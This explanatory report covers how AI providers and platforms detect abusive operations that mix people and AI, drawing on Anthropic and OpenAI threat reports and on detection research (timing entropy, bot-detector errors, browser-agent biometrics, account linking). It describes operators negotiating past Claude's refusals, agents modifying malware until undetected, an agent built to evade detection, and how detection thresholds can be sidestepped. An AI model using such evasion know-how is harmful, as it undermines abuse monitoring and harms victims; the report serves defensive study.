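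By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One such attacker was GTG-20006, an espionage group whose behaviour matched public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. It used AI at every stage, from researching targets to organising hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also checked whether security products detected the group's tools and, if so, altered the tools until they went undetected. The person in charge stepped in mainly to revise the written instructions for these workflows.

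Anthropic identified more than 20 target organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government and military. That count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's planning or scouting, so CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* overstates the finding when it says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations through one of its platforms. Microsoft had separately published an account of another of the group's methods in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for this case.

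GTG-20006 relied on its agents more for some tasks than for others. Anthropic cites it as an example of a group in which a person made each targeting decision, but also reports that scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access and collected victims' files with no human involvement.

Human attention is scarce in these operations, and where people spend it can be revealing. Another group, GTG-10007, included two Chinese undergraduates and ran 13 agents that collected documents on a schedule, even when no one was working. Its automated scouting covered government networks in several regions, but the operators' hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China.

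People still do some jobs because the work is physical. A group in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software for rockets, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. The members then test-fired a rocket themselves. Anthropic believes that the test failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to work out why. A provider may learn about offline events only when an operator asks the model about them.

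In 2026, Anthropic concluded that people generally still make the decisions that matter most to them, such as whom to target, how to make money from the results and whether the work is good enough. A year earlier, it had concluded from the extortion case that AI was making strategic decisions about targeting and money. The newer conclusion covers many more operations, but both can be true, because a lone criminal in a hurry may delegate choices that an intelligence service would not. People directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins that Anthropic reported, so more AI autonomy does not mean more harm.

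### Running the campaign elsewhere

AI providers cannot see much of the human work in political influence operations. The Malaysian election platform that Anthropic calls GTG-84005 had about a thousand fake accounts on X but only one account with Anthropic. Anthropic traced the platform to a technology firm in Istanbul that sold political manipulation as a service. The firm used Claude to build a system that profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies, managed the fake accounts and rewrote articles for an invented news site called Malaysia Pulse.

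People chose whom to promote and whom to smear. Customers of the platform could set how many artificial views a politician received, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The operators also had Claude draft dossiers with invented allegations against an opposition politician and civil society groups. Claude refused or partly refused several times, once after identifying a document as political defamation, but the operators negotiated milder wording and continued.

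Anthropic could see how the firm built the system and X could see what the accounts did with it, but neither had complete information. Anthropic could not verify the millions of likes and views that the firm's own dashboard recorded for one official. Anthropic rated the campaign two on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an influence operation spreads. A campaign at that level has reached several platforms but shows no sign of spreading within real communities.

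The number of accounts an operation has at a provider does not reliably indicate its size. One Claude account supported a thousand fake users in Malaysia, while one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to run a single fake-news business. Each time it ran, one of that person's scripts requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. A second script queued the finished videos on YouTube.

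Software can also keep working after an AI provider bans the account used to build it. In Mali, a consultant used one Claude subscription to develop a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform ran on local computers with local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

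OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers two campaigns in which the model had a smaller part. The Russian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with ChatGPT. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did produce some, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

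The most valuable workers in the Dark Clark operation did not know they were part of it. The operators used a fake persona called Mia Clark to run the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank on relations between India and Latin America. Its local employees did research in good faith and wrote much of what it published. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, OpenAI worked out who was in control from internal reports that discussed pay scales, hiring and firing. Checking the employees' own writing for AI-generated text would not have exposed the arrangement, because they had written it themselves.

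The internal reports gave OpenAI an unusually wide view of the campaign, including events on platforms it could not monitor. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, noted that the reports also tied to Russia some campaigns that no one had publicly attributed before. But the operators were writing for a boss and had a strong incentive to exaggerate. They said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist, and matching stories did appear in the Peruvian and Polish press. Bot Mutiny reports that they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI still rated the campaign at five on the Breakout Scale, its highest rating so far, partly because some of the fakes had spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

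The operators of the Iranian campaign in the same report posed as seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. ChatGPT polished the articles and drafted the emails to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI rated the articles at four and the comments at two, although the same people had produced both with the same model. Much of the difference was probably because the outlets already had readers.

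Internal paperwork has exposed other campaigns. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the operation had gone ahead without the model's help. The reports described a much larger programme with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back for editing.

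Operators also use models to manage people. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator who ran propaganda through a local radio station had Claude write employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. Claude also wrote the criteria for judging the staff's articles. The operator scored the articles against these criteria, then had Claude recommend whom to keep and whom to dismiss. Anthropic connected this operator to Politology, an organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group's influence work. OpenAI also found signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology, but did not formally attribute the campaign. The two companies may have been looking at different offices of the same organisation.

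### What the published cases leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic decide which cases to publish, and they can publish only operations they have caught. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent operators who tell a model too much. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian propagandists hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. A scam office that used a model only for translation and kept its records in a spreadsheet would be much harder to find, and the published cases cannot show how common such offices are.

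Providers also depend on outside tips to discover operations. Anthropic found one in the Central African Republic after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, and one in Kenya after a tip from OpenAI. Providers may be less likely to learn of campaigns in countries with fewer investigators. An operation that uses only models running on its own computers leaves no records with a provider.

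Impact figures are the weakest part of the record because many come from the operators. Date Bait's workers were reporting to supervisors, the Malaysian platform had a product to sell, and Dark Clark's staff had to justify their work, so each had a motive to inflate the results. Outside evidence, such as a press report, a police warning or an official denial, is more reliable, but it usually confirms only that something happened, not how much harm it did.

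The evidence about who did what is better but uneven. A provider has a direct record of what its model produced, but it has to infer most of the human work from prompts and pasted messages. Anthropic could count 2.36 million messages from the dating personas in its logs, but those logs could not contain the gig workers' video calls. Because such logs miss much of the human work, estimates of AI's share that rely on them are likely to be too high.

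## Signals within a single account

A provider infers most of an operation's human work from what people type, so it learns little about operators who type nothing revealing. It can also look at how an account behaves over time. If a person and a program share the account, their different habits may show in the timing, wording or purpose of its requests. Most research on such accounts uses data from Twitter, where researchers could collect an account's posting history.

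### Timing, text and account details

For *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2012) collected 512,407 accounts and more than 40 million tweets to find out whether a program could tell people, bots and cyborgs apart. They first sorted 6,000 accounts by hand, 2,000 of each type, and called an account a cyborg if its history contained evidence of both a person and a program. Many cyborgs belonged to companies, whose software posted headlines all day while an employee occasionally talked to customers.

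The classifier used three kinds of evidence. The first was the entropy, or unpredictability, of the gaps between tweets, which is low when a timer sends the tweets and usually high when a person does. The second was a spam filter that compared the text with known spam. The third was account details, such as the software that sent each tweet, the ratio of followers to accounts followed, and the number of links. Bots averaged 97 links per 100 tweets, compared with 29 for people. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, combined the evidence to assign a label.

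| Actual type | Labelled human | Labelled cyborg | Labelled bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cyborg | 3.3% | 91.6% | 5.1% |
| Bot | 0% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The classifier's overall accuracy was 96.0%. Timing was the most useful single feature, with 82.8% accuracy on its own. The classifier reliably distinguished people from bots, and nearly all of its errors involved cyborgs. It labeled some cyborgs as human because their owners replied to followers by hand, which made the timing less regular.

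The test was probably easier than real use. The researchers had looked at spam, posting software and follower counts when they sorted the accounts, so the accuracy partly measures how well the classifier reproduced their judgement. They also discarded accounts they could not classify, which may have included some of the most thoroughly mixed ones. On the full collection, the classifier labelled 36.2% of accounts as cyborgs and 10.5% as bots. If that is even roughly right, mixed control was far too common on Twitter to be suspicious in itself.

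### What one entropy figure hides

A simplified version of the timing test shows why cyborgs are hard to recognise. It sorts the gaps between an account's messages into eight bins by length and calculates the entropy in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of gaps in each bin.

A script that sends a message every ten minutes puts all its gaps in one bin, so the entropy of those gaps is 0 bits. If a person's gaps are spread evenly over the eight bins, each bin has p = 1/8 and the entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight bins.

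Suppose the script and the person share an account, and the script produces 90% of the gaps. The script's bin holds that 90% plus an eighth of the person's 10%, or 91.25%. Each of the other seven bins holds 1.25%. The entropy of the whole history is about 0.67 bits, with 0.12 from the large bin and 0.55 from the seven small ones.

A fully automated script that is sometimes slow can produce the same figure. If 82.5% of its gaps fall in one bin and 17.5% in the next, its entropy is also about 0.67 bits. No threshold on the pooled entropy can therefore distinguish the two accounts.

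Measuring entropy in separate time windows can distinguish the person from the script. If the person works from nine until noon and the script runs for the rest of the day, entropy is 3 bits in the morning and 0 in the other hours. This works only if they take turns. If the person types while the script is running, many gaps begin with a message from one and end with a message from the other, which blurs both patterns. Short windows also contain little data. In a history of 200 gaps, the person would have contributed only 20, or two or three per bin, so the estimate would be rough. Chu and colleagues ran their timing test only on accounts with more than 100 tweets.

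Their own measure, corrected conditional entropy, also accounts for the order of the gaps. A script that alternates between waits of one minute and five minutes has a simple entropy of 1 bit, but its conditional entropy is 0 because each wait is completely predictable from the one before. In a short history, most long sequences of gaps occur only once, which makes behaviour look more predictable than it is. The measure therefore adds a correction that grows with the share of unique sequences. It should catch more scripts than simple entropy does, but it still gives one figure for the whole account.

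### Accounts that keep changing label

*Cyborgs for strategic communication on social media* (Ng, Robertson and Carley, 2024) defines cyborgs by how an account's bot score changes over time. The researchers studied 3.1 million Twitter accounts that stayed active through many months of discussion about the coronavirus pandemic or the 2020 US election. The detector BotHunter scored each account daily from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated a score of 0.70 or more as a bot. They classed an account as a cyborg if its label switched between bot and human at least about three times a month and its score changed by at least 0.10 on average. By this definition, 15.9% of the accounts in the pandemic data and 21.4% in the election data were cyborgs.

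Those percentages depend heavily on where the researchers put the thresholds. They set both at about the 75th percentile of the accounts they studied, which guaranteed that a sizeable minority would qualify. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of how many accounts a person and a program shared.

An imperfect detector will also produce flips when nothing about the account has changed. Suppose a bot runs the same way all month, but the detector mislabels it as a person on a random 6% of days. Most of these mistakes cause two flips, one into the wrong label and one back, so the bot would average about 3.3 flips in 30 days. The minimum change in score excludes accounts that hover around the threshold, but not those on which the detector makes larger errors.

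Detectors do make such errors. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months from Botometer, the bot detector that social scientists used most. At a threshold of 0.76, 27.2% of a group made up mostly of openly declared bots crossed the threshold at least once, as did 7.4% of German members of parliament and 0.6% of members of the US Congress. It is unlikely that people occasionally took over a quarter of the bots, so a change of label is weak evidence that control of an account has passed between a person and software. These figures cannot be used to estimate how many of Ng and colleagues' cyborgs were mistakes, because that study used a different detector and a much stricter criterion than a single crossing in three months.

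Many of the cyborgs were legitimate. Ng and colleagues checked a sample by hand and classed 36% as activists and 27% as politicians, celebrities or other well-known people. One British politician appeared to use automation to share details of vaccination centres and wrote personal messages herself. The researchers acknowledge that some apparently automated phases may have been social media managers retweeting by hand, in which case two people shared the account and no software was involved. It is unclear from Twitter's suspensions how many cyborgs were abusive, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the share suspended, from about a quarter to more than half.

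### How many people a detector flags by mistake

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also tested Botometer as a way to count bots. They resampled their accounts so that 15% were bots, an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole, and again applied a threshold of 0.76, taken from a published study. Of the accounts Botometer flagged, 41% belonged to people, and it missed about 80% of the bots.

These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the people, but because people outnumbered bots by almost six to one, they still made up two-fifths of the flagged accounts. Chu and colleagues tested their classifier on equal numbers of people, cyborgs and bots, so its 96.0% accuracy does not show how many of its flags would be correct on a real platform. Wrong flags would make up a larger share for an AI provider, where the base rate is probably much lower than 15%.

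Errors were also more common in some groups than others. In a sample of only the bots and German politicians, 76% of the accounts Botometer flagged belonged to the politicians. The researchers checked all 27 wrongly flagged politicians and found only one who might have looked automated, because she had set her Facebook posts to also appear on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly tweeted during the study. A provider could easily make the same mistake with new or occasional customers, because their short histories give a detector little data.

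Botometer's developers released an improved version around the time the critique appeared. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agreed that it performed better but thought several of their objections still applied, including the shortage of non-English training data. They recommended that researchers check flagged accounts by hand and use the detector as only one step in an investigation.

### Accounts that language models run

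Detectors like these learned from bots that posted repetitive or clumsy text. An operator can now have a language model write every post, and *TRACE-Bot* (Wang and Lin, 2026) reports that accounts run this way noticeably reduce the performance of leading detectors. Language models can also improve detection. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) describes gains of up to nine percentage points in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on a standard collection of Twitter accounts. It also warns that a detector may learn quirks of the collection, such as groups of accounts that happen to retweet one another, and then fail on other accounts.

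One response is to rely less on text. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, used 2,432 Twitter accounts to compare a text-only detector with one that used account age, follower counts, profile details and the form of the username. The account-history detector reached an AUC of 0.977 and the text detector 0.830. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Katyal then altered the bots' tweets to resemble human ones, with fewer links, hashtags and capital letters. On the accounts set aside for this test, the text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account-history detector's hardly changed.

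The comparison makes account history look more reliable than it probably is. Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts in the collection and only 1% of the bots, so the detector was partly separating prominent people from bots. Katyal's alterations followed simple rules and did not use a language model. Operators can also steal accounts that already have a history, or buy them from merchants like those who held Twitter accounts for a month before selling them to build up that history. Account age is an especially poor guide to mixed control, since the cyborgs that Ng and colleagues found were older, on average, than either the bots or the human accounts.

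The closest study of mixed control in AI-run accounts comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent on a fixed schedule to read the site and perhaps post. People could also tell their agents to post at any time. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent would post at regular intervals unless a person prompted it. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li treated a result below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence.

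Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were labelled autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% ambiguous. The labels were not very stable. Some accounts that looked regular over ten days looked irregular over fourteen.

However, irregular timing does not require a person. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time. The gaps between its posts will vary widely, and Li's measure will be about 0.95, near the top of the ambiguous range, without any human involvement. Any change in the agent's instructions would add variation, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, counted six changes to Moltbook's instructions in 40 days. One redesign of the agents' routine halved the number of posts per day.

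Li tested the labels against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. If the labels were right, the two groups should have returned at different speeds. The paper is inconsistent about which group came back first, so the shutdown confirms little. The labels also were not significantly related to promotional content or to the owners' profiles. Posting at regular intervals is reasonable evidence of a schedule, but irregular posting could come from a person or from an agent that does not post every time it runs.

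### What carries over to accounts with an AI provider

None of these studies examined accounts with an AI provider, so we can only infer how their findings apply to one. Signals based on followers have no counterpart there, but some others do. Twitter recorded which program sent each tweet, and an AI provider similarly knows whether a request came from its chat app, its coding agent or its API.

The gaps between requests are probably less informative than the gaps between tweets. A script that waits for each answer before sending the next request leaves a longer gap when the answer is long, and an agent pauses while its tools run, so a fully automated account can have very irregular timing. Daily and weekly patterns should be more reliable, because they depend on when people are at work.

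A one-person version of the invented scam office might use a single API account. Overnight, a script sends 500 requests for opening messages that differ only in the target's name and city. From ten in the morning until seven in the evening, with a break at two, the operator types short prompts with spelling mistakes and pastes in replies from targets. At the end of the day, the same account sends a request for a table of who has paid, who is wavering and how much each might still send.

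The working hours show only that a person is involved. Google noticed a similar schedule among account hijackers, who took lunch at the same time, but an honest small business would keep similar hours. A mix of repeated and hand-typed requests is slightly more informative. It suggests that somebody is running a script and doing by hand whatever the script cannot, which is how a hybrid operation works. But developers produce the same mix when they test a prompt by hand and then run it on a thousand records.

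The table of payments is much stronger evidence because it shows what the other requests are for. A provider that saw only the love letters might think their author was a translator or a novelist. Date Bait's staff reports and victim lists helped OpenAI in the same way. A call centre may also translate conversations and rank its staff, so the provider needs to know whether the reports measure resolved complaints or money from people who believe they are in love. A person or an automated system has to read the text to find out, and under zero data retention no text is stored.

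The entropy example suggests a way to look for such combinations. A monitor could divide the account's history into scripted batches, typed conversations and paperwork, then check whether one honest customer would plausibly produce all three. An average over the whole month would mostly reflect the opening messages. This method fails if the operator keeps the paperwork in one account and the victims' messages in another, because investigators would first have to notice similarities between the accounts.

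### Typing and mouse movements

On a web page, a defender can collect more direct evidence of who is operating an account by running a script that records each key press, scroll and mouse movement. People type, scroll and move the mouse in characteristic ways, which researchers call behavioural biometrics.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compares how people and AI browser agents, which operate an ordinary web browser on a user's behalf, behave on a website built for the study. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, each completed 1,000 trials in which they booked flights, shopped or wrote in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks. The students moved the mouse in continuous curves, typed at an uneven pace and often pressed one key before releasing the previous one. The agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. Three agents pasted text instead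 of typing it, and some of the others left only a few milliseconds between keystrokes.

A classifier that used these differences identified the students and each agent almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. Details of the browser and computer gave a score of only about 0.82, because several agents ran in identical browsers. Wang and colleagues also tested the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. These fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself.

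The near-perfect score depended on the classifier being trained and tested on the same tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding the browser details brought it back above 0.93. Part of the drop may come from misidentifying one agent as another, which matters less to a defender who only wants to know whether a person is present.

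Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, found that detection also depends on which labels a classifier can assign. They tested four classifiers whose only labels were "human" and "bot". Three of them each labeled between 30% and 39% of AI agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label, the classifiers they retrained detected every agent.

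Those classifiers detected how the agents controlled the browser, not how an AI model thinks. The agents used Playwright, a common automation tool that does not produce the stream of small pointer movements that a physical mouse does. Because those movements were missing, the classifiers could identify the agents even when they replayed recordings of real people's mouse paths. However, the human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents were filling in forms, reading Wikipedia and doing other tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the task affects these measurements, so the classifiers may have partly learned to tell CAPTCHAs from other work. The researchers also generated the bot sessions artificially, but this does not affect the comparison between agents and people.

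More recent work has superseded these results. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent to avoid detection. It passed every check in their test, although the timing between its actions still differed from a person's. Behavioural biometrics can therefore identify ordinary browser agents much more reliably than agents designed to evade detection.

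For an AI provider, the bigger limitation is that API traffic contains no such evidence. A customer's software sends finished text, so the provider cannot record how anyone wrote it. The provider could collect keystrokes in its own chat app, but workers who paste in victims' messages and copy out the replies would type very little. Dating sites and social networks are better placed to collect this data because operators and agents talk to victims on their pages. Collecting it also reduces privacy, since typing patterns can link one person's activity across devices, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking.

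### What set the most dangerous accounts apart

An AI provider can also examine an account's requests as a whole. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) did this for the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse. They matched a summary of each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded 13,873 examples of 482 techniques. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the threat the actor posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm.

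The median account used 16 techniques. The researchers suggest that five years earlier, that range might have indicated a mature, well-funded group. A model can now supply skills that an attacker lacks, and the number of techniques correlated only weakly with risk (r = 0.27, or about 7% of the variation in scores). Technical skill had a similar correlation with risk (r = 0.28). About 80% of the actors had misused Claude Code. Actors who used only the chat app, only the API or only coding tools had similar risk scores.

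The kind of technique an account used indicated risk better than the number of techniques. Only 54 of the accounts used Claude for lateral movement, spreading from one computer to others inside a network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. Most attackers used Claude to prepare, for example by writing malicious software, and far fewer used it to work inside a network they had already entered.

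The researchers considered orchestration the most important signal, meaning the way an attacker connects separate steps so that an agent can carry them out in sequence. Their main example is the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used 30 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used nearly as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it connected Claude Code to hacking tools and let it move from one stage of an attack to the next.

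The evidence for orchestration is weaker than the evidence against counting techniques. It rests mainly on that one campaign. The risk score also includes the model's contribution, so an attacker who gives more of the work to an agent will tend to score higher by definition. ATT&CK has no category for an agent that runs a whole attack on its own, so the researchers could not count orchestration across the 832 accounts as they had counted techniques.

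The researchers also studied only accounts that Anthropic had already banned and that had enough detail to analyse. The study therefore compares attackers only with each other. It gives no false positive rate because it doesn't measure how many innocent security testers use 16 techniques or move through a network with permission. A wide range of attack techniques might still be a good way to tell attackers from ordinary customers, even though it is a poor way to rank attackers.

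Anthropic is developing signals for long sequences of autonomous actions and for decisions an agent makes during an attack. Honest developers also give agents long tasks, so length alone will not be enough. A useful signal would have to distinguish an agent repairing its owner's software from one collecting passwords on somebody else's network.

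## Signals that tie separate accounts to one operation

Suppose a scam office keeps its table of payments in one account and only love letters in others. If the provider can link these accounts, the table becomes evidence about all of them. But linking shows only that accounts have something in common, such as an owner, an employer or a piece of software. A law firm with twelve subscriptions would be as easy to link as the scam office. The provider still needs separate evidence of abuse, and linking helps it decide which other accounts that evidence concerns.

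### From shared features to a group

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) described a general procedure for linking accounts and showed that several earlier methods were special cases of it. They designed it for social media, but an AI provider could follow the same steps.

An analyst starts by guessing what the members of an operation would share that independent users would not. For the scam office, this could be a payment card, a device, a network address, a registration time, an uploaded file, a prompt template or a habit of doing the same things at the same time. The analyst leaves out accounts with very little activity, because two accounts with three prompts each can easily match by chance.

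The analyst then builds a network that connects each account to its features, giving rare features more weight than common ones. From this, the analyst builds a second network of accounts only. Two accounts are strongly linked in it if they share many features or very rare ones.

After deleting the weak links, the analyst looks for groups. The simplest method is to find connected components, which are sets of accounts joined by a chain of links. Suppose workers 1 to 4 in the office share a card, workers 4 and 5 write to the same victim, and worker 5 and the manager upload the same price list. Worker 1 and the manager share nothing directly, but all six accounts end up in one group.

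Finally, people review the groups. Pacheco and colleagues recommend this step because the procedure cannot show whether the coordination is malicious, or whether people or programs are behind it.

### How much a coincidence is worth

At a provider with 10 million accounts, a VPN exit address used by 1 account in 100 would have 100,000 users, and the office's twelve accounts would be hard to pick out among them. If 1 account in a million used a particular payment card, only ten accounts would share it, and an investigator could review them all in an afternoon.

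Inverse document frequency is a common way to measure this difference. Search engines use it to stop common words from dominating their results. It gives each feature a weight of ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that have the feature. The table applies this formula to invented figures.

| Shared feature | Accounts that have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| VPN exit address | 100,000 (1 in 100) | 4.6 |
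| Prompt template from a popular website | 50,000 (1 in 200) | 5.3 |
| Sign-up in the same hour | 1,000 (1 in 10,000) | 9.2 |
| Payment card | 10 (1 in 1 million) | 13.8 |
| Identical uploaded price list | 5 (1 in 2 million) | 14.5 |

The card has three times the weight of the address. Because the weights are logarithms, this means an unrelated account is 10,000 times less likely to share the card by accident than to share the address.

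Adding two features' weights is equivalent to multiplying their chances of coincidence. A shared address and a shared sign-up hour together score 13.8, the same as the card, because 1/100 × 1/10,000 is one in a million. This is correct only if the features are independent. If a university tells new students to sign up during their first lecture, hundreds of them will share both an address and an hour, and the sum will count one cause twice.

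A rare feature shared by two accounts is strong evidence that they are linked. The lack of a match is only weak evidence that they are separate, because an operator can give every worker a different card, and merchants sell accounts that have no network address in common.

Even very unlikely coincidences happen when a provider compares every account with every other. Ten million accounts form about 50 trillion pairs. If two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of making the same kind of request in a given hour, the chance that they match on five separate occasions is 1 in 10 billion, but about 5,000 unrelated pairs would still match that often. Large platforms have therefore looked for bigger groups of accounts that keep matching.

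### Accounts that act in step

Facebook built one such system, *CopyCatch*, to find fake Likes on the Pages of businesses and other organisations. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) explained that spammers had trouble getting control of many accounts, so they reused the same ones for different customers. CopyCatch searches for a group of accounts that Liked several of the same Pages, with the group's Likes for each Page falling within a short period. It also catches members of the group that skipped a few of the Pages.

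Beutel and colleagues illustrated the effect with limits of 20 accounts, five Pages and one week, which are not the limits Facebook uses. Suppose a spammer with 1,000 accounts wants to promote 100 Pages. All 1,000 accounts can safely Like the first four Pages, because a suspicious group must have five in common. From the fifth Page on, only 19 accounts can Like each Page in the same week. The spammer can therefore deliver 5,824 Likes at once instead of 100,000, and after that each Page can gain fewer than 20 a week.

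A limit that strict on individual accounts would also affect ordinary users, since most of the spammer's accounts would have Liked only a handful of Pages. The calculation assumes that the spammer serves customers one at a time, with as many accounts as possible for each. The spammer might do better with a different schedule, but finding the best one was an unsolved mathematical problem at the time.

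Facebook tested CopyCatch on up to 10.4 billion Likes. Investigators examined 22 randomly chosen groups that it had caught and found that all of them involved deceit. With a sample that small, up to about one in eight of the groups CopyCatch caught could still have been mistakes.

Only five of the 22 groups consisted of fake accounts. Another 13 came from malicious browser extensions, so many of the accounts probably belonged to real people who did not know what their browsers were doing. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent Likes and stopped them from Liking Pages for a month. This response suited the evidence, which showed that the accounts were under common control but not that their owners had done anything wrong.

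In *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) extended the idea to actions an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, counts two actions as a match if they come from the same network address, or have the same target, within a set time such as an hour. To measure how similar two accounts are, it divides the number of matches by the number of distinct actions they took, counting each match once. If each account uploads ten photos in a week and eight of them match, the similarity is 8/12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, then groups all accounts joined by a chain of links.

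In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked samples and, for every type of activity, confirmed at least 99% of the accounts as malicious. Facebook's other defences had missed most of the accounts, including 76% of those caught for Page Likes, 89% for Instagram follows and 98% at login.

Cao and colleagues suggest that attackers synchronise their accounts for economic reasons. They rent computers by the hour, and their customers order a certain number of followers by a certain date. An attacker who spread the work over more time or more addresses would be harder to detect but would earn less. This pressure may be weaker in a romance scam, which can take months and has no customer waiting for delivery.

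SynchroTrap's accuracy also depended on ignoring small groups. Facebook kept only clusters of more than 200 accounts because, in its experience, nearly every account in clusters that large was malicious. That cutoff would exclude the twelve-account office and many of the operations that AI providers have reported. A provider that lowered it to ten would find more operations, but would also flag far more families, classes and small businesses.

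### Judging an account by its neighbours

Links can also help a platform assess a single account. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook system that examines an account's connections, including friends, groups, devices and network addresses. An operator can decide how many friend requests an account sends, but has little control over how many its friends send.

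The system calculates more than 20,000 features from an account's neighbours and their neighbours, such as the average age of its friends' accounts. It samples up to 50 neighbours for each feature to limit computation. It leaves out the account's own features because, in an earlier experiment, a spam detector came to rely on whether a user posted links and flagged almost everyone who did.

Reliable labels were scarce, so training had two stages. A neural network first learned general patterns from about 30 million accounts that user reports and simple rules had marked as abusive. A second model then learned from 240,000 accounts that people had labelled.

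Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had already passed several of Facebook's other checks. At a threshold where 95% of its flags were correct (95% precision), it found half of the abusive accounts. A model that used only each account's own behaviour could not reach 95% precision at any threshold. Over a month of live use, the system's precision stayed above 97%, and abusive accounts made up 3.8% of active accounts, compared with an estimated 5.2% without the system, a reduction of 27%.

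Deep Entity Classification scores individual accounts but does not group them, so an investigator would still have to work out who was behind them. Its main lesson for AI providers is that connections can expose accounts whose own behaviour looks normal. An AI provider's customers do not have friends on the service, but the provider can link them to other accounts that use the same card, device or address. It could then calculate what share of those linked accounts it had already banned.

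Such a score would probably be less reliable than Facebook's. A Facebook account may have hundreds of friends, so a few bad ones make little difference to the average, but an AI account may have only two or three neighbours, so one abuser on the same VPN could make an honest customer look suspicious.

### Why coordination exposes accounts that people run

Suppose a manager tells ten workers to promote a product before noon. Each worker types at an uneven pace, makes mistakes and takes breaks, so every account could pass a test of human timing. But all ten accounts promote the same product that morning and another the next day. This pattern comes from the manager's instructions, so it appears whether people or programs carry them out.

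Pacheco and colleagues found coordination among Twitter accounts, much of which a search for bots alone would have missed. They used their procedure on five collections of accounts and had bot scores for three of them. Coordinated accounts were more likely than others to have high bot scores, but in two of the three collections, most coordinated accounts had low, human-like scores. These low scores do not prove that people ran the accounts, because bot detectors also miss many real bots.

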